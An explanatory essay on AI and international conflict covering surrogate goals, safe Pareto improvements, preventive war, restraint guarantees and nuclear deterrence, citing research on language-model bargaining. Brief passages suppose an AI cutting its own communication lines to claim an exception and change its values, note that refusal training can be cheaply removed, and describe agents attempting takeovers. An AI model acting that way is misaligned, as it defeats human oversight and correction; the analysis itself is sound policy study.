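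This is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in the instructions given to negotiating agents that leaves every side at least as well off however the bargaining goes. An imposed 50–50 split would not qualify, because a country that would have got 70 would lose 20. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) similarly compares a game of Chicken with a game in which both players receive $5. Which is better depends on how the players would have played Chicken.

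The argument assumes that the representatives treat the two versions alike. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally as a rule that if two games have the same structure, and neither contains a choice that is always worse than another, their outcomes correspond. People might not follow this rule, since a government that hesitates to send troops may happily send surveyors. States might find it easier to make AI systems follow it exactly.

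A simulated war, like the one in a sealed box described earlier, could serve the same purpose as the surveyors, provided the systems still bargained exactly as hard as before. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

He also gives an example in which the improvement doesn't prevent the conflict. Two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands half the influence over those values, and the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They change their programs so that, if both programs allow renegotiation and the negotiation fails, each side attempts a takeover without using the doomsday device. Their demands stay the same, and they still fight, but far less destructively.

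### Surrogate goals

A related idea is to give an AI system a *surrogate goal*, a harmless goal meant to draw threats away from what its principal cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's company unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's company is unharmed.

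A state could reduce its losses from threats by making its system value a decoy. Suppose A demands an island from B and threatens to wreck B's power grid, which would leave A 10 points worse off and B 40. B's system gives in 70 percent of the time and A carries out the threat the other 30 percent, so B loses 12 points on average, on top of whatever it concedes. B then builds an empty dummy power station and makes its system value the dummy as much as the grid. If A would lose only 9 points by attacking the dummy, it has a reason to threaten the dummy instead. A gets the island just as often, but when B refuses, B loses only an empty building.

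If both attacks take A the same resources, it has no reason to prefer the dummy. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making the system care slightly more about the surrogate goal than the real one. Another option, mentioned by Oesterheld and colleagues, is to make the system less likely to give in to threats against the real target. This could backfire if A failed to notice the surrogate goal and threatened the grid anyway.

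B can use a surrogate goal without estimating its own bargaining strength, which it would have to do if it offered A a payment to leave it alone. A also loses nothing if B uses a surrogate goal, whereas it would lose if B's system refused every threat.

### Would the rival believe it?

A surrogate goal works only if A believes that B's system cares about the dummy. B's government would find it hard to explain to its citizens why it had given up an island to save an empty building. If A expects the government to overrule its system, A will threaten the grid instead of the dummy. A might inspect the system's code or weights, but the obstacles to reading a rival's system apply here too. The inspection also would not reveal what the government would do.

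DiGiovanni suggests that B could compensate A for taking this risk. B's system could respond to a threat against the dummy that takes few resources as strongly as it would to a threat against the grid that takes many more. The fewer resources the threat against the dummy takes, the more doubt A can tolerate before it goes back to threatening the grid. B would have to decide how much this was worth, because threats that take few resources are also easier to make often.

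Even if both states could verify everything, making a clash less harmful might encourage them to demand more. In the desert example, a clash with surveyors is worth 30 to each country instead of 20. If the countries know this when they decide how aggressive their representatives should be, demanding 70 is better than a certain 50 when the other side is more than 50 percent likely to yield. Without surveyors, the threshold is 60 percent. In the table with four cases, committing would then never do worse than staying flexible. If both countries always committed as a result, each would get 30, less than the 37 it could expect on average when a clash meant war.

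The improvement is therefore safe only if the demands don't rise in response to it. DiGiovanni describes two ways to state this condition. Under *participation independence*, a system makes the same demand whether or not its rival joins the scheme. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the rival would not join. A system that demands 60 from everyone, but would have demanded 50 if it had known that the rival would stay out, meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary.

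The states could also disagree about which improvement to use. A might insist on a simulated war while B insists on surveyors, and their demands would again be incompatible. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) offers a partial answer for programs that can read each other, as in program equilibrium. When their demands clash, the programs "renegotiate" and replace the wasteful outcome with one better for both.

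DiGiovanni explains that this can guarantee each side at least what it would have got by giving in completely. If A and B both demand 70, each can be sure of 30. A doesn't reward aggression if, after a clash, it offers B no more than B would have got by conceding. However, the result assumes that the two sides commit themselves simultaneously and can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. Each must also believe that a rival that stays out of the scheme won't bargain harder against those that join. DiGiovanni adds that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

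### What researchers are testing

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on. An early system, or the people in charge of it, might make a crude commitment that rules out these improvements. The center's 2026 agenda therefore includes tests of whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, research on when each side would want to take part in a safe Pareto improvement, and advice for AI companies on keeping the option open. DiGiovanni reports that current models mostly reason poorly about these ideas, even with a lot of background material, though he calls this evidence anecdotal.

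Oesterheld and colleagues have tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model was as likely to give in to one as to the other. They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The researchers explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model further so that it would respond to the surrogate threat as it had responded to the ordinary one.
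- **Three separate steps.** The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model rewrote it as an ordinary threat. It then answered the rewritten version in a fresh conversation, without seeing the original.
- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This was the same procedure, with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning and a three-step method matched the two responses about equally well, and both did far better than simple prompting. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Prompting and fine-tuning caused strong unwanted changes in behaviour on some tests and for some models.

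The three steps take place in separate conversations because a model that can see it is facing a surrogate threat might be less willing to give in, knowing that no real harm will follow. Hiding this from a superintelligence would be much harder, so it would have to care about the surrogate goal while fully understanding why it had one. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is old by 2026 standards, and the models could only choose whether to give in. The tests show that a developer can make a model respond in the intended way, but they don't measure whether a hostile state would believe that the model would respond that way.

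### Red lines and standing orders

Much of the race to commit may take place between governments before their superintelligences exist. Governments already announce red lines, pass laws about territory and give their forces standing orders, often to convince a rival that they are committed. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005, for example, provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes.

Human governments usually leave themselves some room to back down. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. After a sarin attack the next year, he asked Congress to approve air strikes and then accepted an agreement to remove the weapons instead. Many critics thought this hurt his credibility, but it let him avoid the strikes. A state-loyal system ordered to enforce a red line literally might not look for such an agreement, or might have no authority to accept one.

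Suppose A's parliament has forbidden its system to accept less than 60 points in a dispute, and B's constitution sets a minimum of 50. The two systems could discover the clash within seconds and know of several settlements that both populations would prefer to war. But they would still have to wait for one state to change its law, which might take months, while the crisis might last only days.

Standing orders can clash even when nobody has set a minimum demand. A might order its system to answer any intrusion into its power grid with an immediate counterattack, while B orders its system to keep probing A's grid whatever A threatens. Each government could see its order as defensive, but carrying out both would start a conflict. Automatic nuclear retaliation is a more dangerous commitment of the same kind.

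Old doctrines could also be very effective against a superintelligence. A law that parliament passed before a rival system existed can't have been a response to that system's policy, so the system would give way to it under the exception raised as a concern in the 2025 post. This gives governments a reason to adopt hard doctrines early, and if both do, their systems inherit incompatible demands.

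A safety rule can cause a related problem. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult humans. A government might hesitate to allow this, because a system could cut its own lines of communication and then claim the exception to change its values for other reasons.

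States could write a way out into their doctrines, for example by letting their systems accept a simulated war or a lottery if the rival's doctrine has the same clause. Surrogate goals may be more urgent because, according to DiGiovanni, they arguably work only if a system adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. A system that already has a surrogate goal has something to lose from threats when it decides how much to demand. If a government sets the demands first, knowing that any attack will hit an empty building, it has much less reason to keep them modest.

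## Would a state attack before its rival's system is ready?

The cases so far have mostly been ones where both states already have a superintelligence. In practice, one state would probably finish its system first, and the other might start a preventive war while it still could.

Suppose states A and B have 100 points to divide this year and another 100 next year. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but B is about to finish a superintelligence, which will cut A's chance to 0.1 by next year. The winner of a war this year would take all 200 points. Each side would lose 10 points by fighting a war in either year. Both states know all these numbers.

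If A attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 points. If it waits, a war next year will be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to it, so B will be able to keep all of next year's points and A will gain nothing by fighting. B can therefore offer at most this year's 100 points for peace. That is 10 less than A expects from war, so A attacks.

B expects 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 points from the war. Both states would be better off if A got 120 points over the two years and B got 80, but B can't make a binding promise to hand over the last 20 next year. Powell traces preventive war to this commitment problem. B can't solve it here even by giving A points in advance.

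A smaller shift in power would not cause a war. If A's chance of winning next year were 0.2 instead of 0.1, it could expect 10 points from fighting then, so B would have to give it at least that much. Waiting would be worth up to 110 points to A, the same as attacking now. If the chance were below 0.2, B could not stop A from attacking even by handing over everything it has today. B could still prevent a war if someone lent it the missing points against its future wealth, but A's chance of winning might fall so far in a single year that few lenders could cover the difference.

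### From the example to superintelligence

A decisive strategic advantage for B would bring A's chance of winning close to zero, well below the point at which B can offer A enough to keep the peace. Delaney stresses that states could accept a rival's superintelligence if its owner could guarantee never to trample other countries and to share the wealth it created. They would much prefer this to risking a nuclear war. He compares their position to Ukraine's. On one view of that war, Ukraine should be willing to give up some land for a ceasefire, but without security guarantees nothing would stop Russia from attacking again to take more.

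Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion while arguing against those who want the United States to race for superintelligence. Supporters of a race assume that the first state to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government that understands it also has a reason to attack a rival's unfinished project. They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and each has a drawback:

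- The rival doesn't realise what is at stake. This contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed.
- The project stays secret, which is probably impossible for something so large.
- The rival thinks it can win the race itself. The race must then be close, and the leader can't be sure of winning it either.

However, the two-year example understates the losses from war. If A would lose more than 20 points by fighting, it would rather take this year's 100 points, and a war between nuclear powers would do far more damage than that. Katzke and Futerman answer that a state might try a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. Because both sides want to avoid a full nuclear war, the attacker might expect the fighting to stay limited.

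Suppose each side would lose 100 points in a nuclear war, so the war would be worth only 20 to A. The states currently divide each year's prize 60–40. If A does nothing, it gets 60 this year and nothing next year. If A launches a limited strike, it loses 5 points but delays B's system by a year. It then gets 60 + 60 − 5 = 115 unless the strike escalates into nuclear war. If r is the chance of escalation, the strike is worth 115 − 95r on average, which is more than 60 as long as r is below about 58 percent. A would therefore accept a better than even chance of nuclear war, even though it considers such a war worse than doing nothing.

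The table gives the highest risk of escalation that A would accept under different conditions.

| | B pays nothing extra | B hands over all of this year's prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The strike always delays B's system | 58% | 16% |
| The strike works half the time | 38% | None |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a generous offer from B could matter even if it didn't fully compensate A. They also leave out what happens after the second year, when B might rebuild its data centres somewhere safer, leaving A to face the same choice again with a much angrier rival.

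### Reasons to expect peace

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, worked through three scenarios in which AGI might lead to a preventive war and concluded that the probability is low in absolute terms. Their assessment rests on judgement, since no state has ever faced a decision about whether to attack a rival over AI.

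The research organisation RAND published a version of the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to the newsletter Import AI, which quotes it at length, the pressure to attack depends on four variables:

1. the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
2. how well an attack would work
3. what it would cost
4. whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

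A state is most likely to attack if its leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the first state to build AGI will keep its lead. They must also believe that force would stop their state's decline with losses they could accept.

A government would have to believe many things at once before it attacked, which helps to explain the low estimate. If it needed to hold four independent beliefs, and had a 50 percent chance of holding each, it would hold all four only about 6 percent of the time. But the beliefs probably aren't independent. A single dramatic demonstration, such as the rival's system breaking into the government's military networks, could convince leaders that the shift in power would be large and fast and that the rival was hostile.

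History gives the low estimate some support. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep it. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. But nobody thought the first bombs would make their owner permanently invulnerable, so these precedents may understate the temptation to attack.

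Leaders might also see nothing worth attacking. One of Delaney's readers expects even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that appear gradually. A rival government would see something more like the spread of computers through the armed forces than the invention of the atomic bomb. If A's chances of winning fell only slightly each year, war might never look better to its leaders than waiting.

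Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The two-year example suggests a possible reason. Suppose B already has a superintelligence and would win a war today with probability 0.9, but A will have one next year and B's chance will then be 0.5. War now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 to B. If B waits, it can count on at most 100 this year and 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 next year, a total of 140. B therefore gains 30 points by attacking, compared with 10 for A in the original example, although B's chance of winning falls by less than A's did. A state with such a lead might also be able to attack without suffering much damage.

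This makes A's position worse before B has finished its system. A has to worry about falling behind and about B attacking if A later starts to catch up.

### How near is the rival?

A doesn't know exactly when B's system will be ready. Return to the case in which war costs each side 10 points, and let u be A's estimate of the chance that B will finish by next year. If B doesn't finish, A's chance of winning stays at 0.6, so A can insist on at least 50 points next year. To keep the peace, B then has to hand over

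60 + 50u

points this year. If A thinks that B has a 20 percent chance of finishing, 70 points are enough. At 80 percent B has to give up all 100, and above that A attacks.

Uncertainty can therefore prevent a war, as long as both states give B the same chance of finishing. Suppose that B's scientists put that chance at 20 percent, but A's spies report 70 percent. A now wants 95 points this year, which would leave B with 5, plus an average of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 next year. That total of 65 is less than the 70 that B expects from war, so they fight because A overestimates B's chance of finishing. As with claims about strength or resolve, A has no reason to believe B's own account of its progress.

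RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* also finds that uncertainty about how large or how near the danger is might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks.

Spies could reduce the uncertainty. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to follow American AI development closely and doubts that American projects will be secure enough to prevent it. China should then be able to judge fairly accurately whether an American superintelligence would disempower it. But the paper also observes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that language models will lead to superintelligence. A government with that view might feel safe for years and then suddenly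 become alarmed.

Delaney thinks more shared knowledge about AI capabilities would probably make war less likely, but he isn't certain, because a state might be more worried once it knew how advanced its rival was. In the example, A would stay at peace if it thought B had a 60 percent chance of finishing, but would attack if it learned the chance was 90 percent. Import AI describes a similar problem with telling politicians about powerful AI, since those who believe in it most strongly are also the most likely to consider an attack.

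### Could the leading state reassure the other?

B might be able to prevent the war by convincing A that it has nothing to fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could do this if it seemed likely to get powerful AI well before its rivals. Patell and Guest say a state is *trampling* when it uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and they define *restraint* as a policy of not trampling even when the state could. Restraint in this sense allows the United States to build the technology and take the lead.

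A preventive war would probably be extremely costly for the United States even if it won, so giving up the ability to dominate other states in order to avoid one could serve America's own interests, not just its adversaries'. During the Cold War, American planners sometimes designed their nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

Any promise would also have to cover private companies, which are building the most capable systems. A rival may not distinguish between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Those writers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

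A rival would have good reasons to doubt the promise. Patell and Guest call one of them the *power-shift problem*. B's behaviour today, when other countries can still punish it, is weak evidence of how it will behave when they can't. A penalty that looks severe today may also be trivial to a state once AI has multiplied its economy many times over.

The *type-shift problem* is that B's intentions may change. In models of signalling, a state's "type" is a hidden characteristic, here how much it would want to dominate its rivals. Most models treat it as fixed, but a new government may be more aggressive, and the same leaders may change their minds once dominance is within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so a rival might assume the worst.

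Patell and Guest work out how much doubt the rival can tolerate. Measure A's losses from the peaceful outcome, and suppose that a preventive war would cost A an amount c and that being trampled would cost it V. If p is the chance that a restrained B will later turn aggressive, waiting costs A an average of pV. A therefore stays at peace only if

p ≤ c / V.

If A would lose 30 in a war and 100 if B trampled it, A would accept up to a 30 percent chance that B changes its mind. That limit rises if war would be more destructive, because A would lose more by attacking.

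### Why an expensive gesture proves little

Patell and Guest show that B cannot prove its restraint by making a large sacrifice that an aggressive state would avoid.

Suppose that a restrained B would gain nothing from dominating A, while an aggressive B would gain 50 points. Either type of B would lose 30 points in a preventive war. A restrained B would give up as much as 30 points to avoid the war. An aggressive B would give up as much as 80, because peace saves it 30 now and lets it gain 50 later. An aggressive B would therefore match any sacrifice a restrained B was willing to make, so A can't tell from the sacrifice which type it faces. Spreading the sacrifice over many years doesn't help if B has to make it however it behaves.

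A penalty that applies only if B breaks its promise works better. With a penalty of 60, even an aggressive B would rather leave A alone than gain 50 and lose 60. A doesn't need to find out what B wants, because both types will behave the same way.

Breaking a promise usually damages a state's reputation, but Patell and Guest think this penalty would probably not be enough on its own to deter a state from doing so. Other states could no longer punish a country that dominated them, and American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Some deterrent would remain, since a country might prefer growing rich peacefully to ruling the world as a tyrant.

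Congress could raise the penalty at home by demanding a say in any first strike, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is likely to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack with AI weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours. Congress could also tighten the rules that let presidents keep covert operations from most of its members for long periods. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI weapons might backfire by leading a rival to think such weapons were on the way.

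### Putting something valuable in escrow

In an *escrow* arrangement, B gives assets to a third party and loses them if it breaks its promise. This penalty doesn't depend on voters or on B's reputation. In the example, an aggressive B would keep its word if it had more than 50 points in escrow.

B can't get the assets back on a fixed date, because it could behave well until then and attack A the next day. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead of money. B could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for ordinary work. The chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if B attacked. Alternatively, B could get its assets back some years after it reached a particular level of AI. A would be safe only for those years, but it might use them to catch up or negotiate.

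The right amount is hard to set. If AI made dominance worth 500 points instead of 50, B would need more than 500 in escrow, and no government today would hand over so much. The amount could increase as B's economy grew. Patell and Guest also speculate about using assets that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Few governments would give up a chance to dominate the world to protect such artefacts, so these assets seem more useful as an addition to chips than as a replacement.

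B might also take the assets back by force. If it had a 50 percent chance of succeeding, the escrow in the original example would have to hold more than 100 points instead of 50. The host country could make recovery harder by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on A, so B would have to strike A and the host at the same time.

### Removing the option

B could go further and make trampling impossible, a measure Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. B could build systems that cannot do dangerous things, such as design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or systems that can but refuse to, even when ordered.

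If A were certain of the guarantee, it would have no reason to fear trampling. But the guarantee has the same problems as treaty-following systems, because B could retrain a system that had passed inspection or build another in secret. Anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse requests. To rule out a hidden project, A might have to track most of the computing power in B's territory.

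Removing only the dangerous abilities would also be difficult. A system that advanced physics or engineering might produce knowledge that B could turn into a weapon without the system's help. It might also help B build a successor without those limits. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system could help build a successor only if that successor carried the same guarantee. But developers need to be able to correct an AI system's goals when they turn out to be wrong, and this rule would make that harder by design. It could also lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

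B could limit its weapons instead of the systems. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed *active shields*, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up a large part of B's arsenal, or A would worry about the rest. They would also have to resist deception from both sides, since B might fake an attack on itself to unlock them and A might hide a real one to keep them locked. It would be easier to agree on missiles that switch themselves off when they cross a border, because they need to detect only their own location.

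A mechanism could also punish B automatically, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres if it launched a first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar feature, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. B can't escape an automatic penalty by bribing or frightening anyone, but a false alarm could leave it defenceless. Patell and Guest describe all of these mechanisms as speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

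### Writing sovereignty into a loyal system

A more modest measure would be to tell the system itself to respect other countries. Patell and Guest suggest adding a commitment to other states' sovereignty to the *model specification*, a document that sets out how a developer wants an AI system to behave. The United States has already promised to respect that sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and elsewhere. Delaney similarly thinks that a superintelligence unwilling to help its own country disempower others would do much to counteract a decisive strategic advantage.

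Such a clause conflicts with a system's loyalty to its state. If B's government orders an attack on A, its system can't both obey the order and respect A's sovereignty. The conflict is smaller if the system is loyal to B's constitution and the constitution contains the clause, though B's leaders might then see a refusal to attack as disloyal and look for a more obedient system.

B could still have a selfish reason to include the clause. While A can attack, a system that A trusts is worth more to B than one that would obey any order. That reason disappears once B has its advantage and A is no longer dangerous. A system that respected sovereignty only to protect B would then have no reason to continue, so the clause would reassure A only if the system valued sovereignty even when doing so no longer helped B.

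Sovereignty also needs a definition. China regards Taiwan as its own territory, so Beijing and Washington could disagree about whether an American system that helped arm the island was respecting Chinese sovereignty. A government could also present an attack as the defence of an ally. Patell and Guest observe that officials partly justified the 2025 American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme this way, and that the same argument could be used to excuse trampling.

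Patell and Guest think even a clause that B could easily remove would have some value as a signal. B could strengthen it by making changes to the specification public and auditing any version without the clause. A government that wanted to drop the clause would then have to do so openly or risk discovery. The clause would be a guarantee only if B's developers could make the system follow it reliably, which they can't yet do.

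### How much reassurance would be enough?

Patell and Guest think that how hard it is for the United States to make a credible promise to a rival depends on what the rival believes. If the rival is very confident that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and that it wants to trample the rival's interests, a credible promise not to do so seems difficult. Several measures together might be enough, but only with a great deal of political effort and some technical breakthroughs.

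They consider it more realistic that the rival will doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the other state would get it, and whether that state would use it against the rival. Restraint could then be particularly effective, because it only has to make the rival somewhat less afraid. Suppose A would attack if it saw more than a 10 percent chance that B would gain a decisive advantage and use it against A. A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that B will get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that B would then use it against A. The overall risk is 12.5 percent, so A attacks. If B's restraint halves the last figure to 25 percent, the risk falls to about 6 percent and A does not attack. If A were certain that B would get the advantage, B would have to reduce that figure to 10 percent.

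The promise might not have to last forever either. If A expects to catch up in five years, it needs to trust B only until then. But B's promise is less credible if B also expects A to catch up, because B might then want a preventive war of its own to preserve its monopoly.

Others doubt that reassurance could ever be enough. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, whom Patell and Guest quote, write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". Patell and Guest object that the pair don't consider whether a state could build that trust deliberately. Delaney thinks promises won't work unless breaking them has serious consequences for the state that made them, but he also thinks that finding better ways to make promises is the most important means of preventing a war caused by AI. One possibility that interests him is lie detection, which could show whether leaders mean to keep a treaty.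 It could show this only for the leaders in office at the time, so it would do little about the type-shift problem.

Katzke and Futerman would prefer that neither state build a superintelligence. They describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose each state gets 50 if neither races and 30 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 45 and leaves the other with nothing. Each state should hold back only if it is more than about 86 percent sure that the other will. Inspections could provide that confidence, and Katzke and Futerman expect them to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. If Delaney's reader is right that superintelligence will look like a commercial product, inspectors will find it much harder to distinguish the two.

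In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put more weight on surviving whatever happens. They want the United States to become more resilient and to develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This could also reduce the pressure to attack. In the two-year example, if A could keep its chance of winning next year at 0.2 or above, B could once again concede enough to prevent the war.

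*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr 2026) proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threatening to attack or sabotage a rival's AI projects. Hendrycks and others have proposed such threats as a way to keep the peace.

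## Could the systems deter one another?

Two states that don't trust each other may keep the peace if each expects that attacking the other would end in its own ruin. This is called deterrence. For it to work, a state must be able to retaliate after an attack, its threat to do so must be believable, and its rival must know both.

Suppose that A could gain 50 points by destroying B's nuclear forces in a surprise attack, but would lose 1,000 if B retaliated. If r is A's estimate of the chance of retaliation, the attack is worth

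50(1 − r) − 1,000r,

which is positive only if r is below about 5 percent. To get r, A multiplies the chance that some of B's weapons survive by the chance that B would then use them. If A puts each of these at 20 percent, r is 4 percent and A attacks. If B's weapons were certain to survive, even a 5 percent chance that B would use them would be enough to deter A.

Deterrence prevents war without settling the dispute. If each side would lose 1,000 points in a war, both prefer any division of a 100-point prize to fighting, so the bargaining range barely narrows down how the prize should be divided. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that disputes between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will take greater risks. The American economy is about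 15 times the size of Russia's, but this gives the United States little leverage on matters that Russia considers vital.

### Could a first strike find every weapon?

A superintelligence might help its state escape retaliation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that sensors might make the ocean "transparent" and expose nuclear submarines, AI might locate every mobile missile launcher, and better defences might shoot down any surviving missiles. They call the result a strategic monopoly. A state could also gain a lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a rival's infrastructure but leaves its nuclear forces intact.

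Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear forces would be very hard to defeat. Submarines are the most difficult target because an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where radar is nearly useless and background noise hides quiet engines. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide. AI could combine sonar with magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls and satellites that look for faint wakes, but the other side could jam the sensors or play recorded submarine noise underwater. A single submarine that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads.

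AI is better suited to finding the trucks on which Russia and China carry some of their missiles. The attacker could train a program on photographs of the trucks, many taken at military parades, and use it to search satellite images. The attacker wouldn't need a truck's exact position, because it could bombard a small area with nuclear warheads. However, a defender with weaker AI could still hang nets over roads, build dummy trucks or drive the real ones faster.

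Missile defence would have to track hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in under 30 minutes. Decoys are often much cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence could miss a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into the country.

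An attacker could instead try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thinks AI could most plausibly help by hacking, though he is very uncertain. The attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and some bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines also carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

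### What would have to be true for it to succeed?

If B has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and A has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, A has only a 33 percent chance of destroying all 110. To bring the risk of a surviving weapon below the 5 percent limit in the example, A would need about a 99.96 percent chance against each. It would also have to hit them almost simultaneously and stop B from firing on warning, all without a full rehearsal.

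The launchers' chances of surviving would not be independent. A new kind of decoy could save half of B's launchers, and a stolen set of movement orders could expose them all. A superintelligence might find such a shared weakness, but A's leaders would have to risk their country on its claim to have found one.

The limit also depends on how much damage A would accept. Winter-Levy says nuclear strategists have long disagreed about this. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal is pointless, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. American policymakers have long favoured *damage limitation*, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If the few surviving weapons would cost A 200 points instead of 1,000, A would accept up to a 20 percent chance of retaliation.

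Higher stakes have a similar effect. If a successful strike brought A permanent dominance worth 1,000 points, A would attack whenever it thought the chance of retaliation was below 50 percent. Superintelligence could therefore weaken deterrence by making victory more valuable, even if it didn't help locate submarines. Winter-Levy notes that leaders know what nuclear war looks like but are much less sure how bad it would be to lose an AI race, which should make them more cautious than the 50 percent threshold suggests.

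Others share the technical doubts. Patell and Guest cite forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely even for the only state with powerful AI. They also cite Mitre and colleagues (2025) for the view that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. However, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. He points out that a successful first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours.

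Deterrence depends largely on whether the defender can adapt as fast as the attacker improves. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. It was never able to destroy them all at once, and the Soviet Union had years to respond. A superintelligence might gain a similar advantage in weeks. Winter-Levy expects governments to take much longer to test and adopt a new capability, though this delay could shrink if the system did most of the planning.

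If both states have superintelligences, B's system can look for the same weaknesses and fix them. B has the easier task, since only a few of its weapons need to survive, while A has to find nearly all of them. Deterrence should therefore be strongest when the systems are about equally capable and weakest when one is far ahead.

### Breakthroughs the rival cannot see

B can see A laying sensors across the ocean or building thousands of interceptors, and can respond. But A might already have enough satellite images to find B's launchers and lack only a program that can interpret them. Winter-Levy warns that B might not notice such a breakthrough, in which case B would keep relying on weapons that no longer protected it.

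A has good reason to keep the breakthrough secret, because B would move its launchers if it knew. If A underestimates B's forces, B would want to correct the mistake, but the simplest way to prove that a submarine can survive is to show where it has been hiding, which makes it easier to find next time. The sealed box described earlier might let the systems compare their estimates without revealing positions, but neither state would want to expose its nuclear plans to software that might leak them.

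Mistaken fears are dangerous too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* examines how both technological progress and beliefs about it affect the risks that states take in bringing AI into nuclear operations. If B wrongly believed that A could track its launchers, it might move them more often, let junior officers fire them or prepare to launch at the first warning. Each step would make B's retaliation more certain but also make an accident more likely.

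### Would an automated threat be more believable?

Even if B's weapons survive, A may doubt that B would use them. Once A has attacked, retaliation can't undo the damage and may bring more. The threat is even less believable if B's survival isn't at stake. B could make it more believable by handing the decision to launch its nuclear weapons to a machine, so that B could no longer back down.

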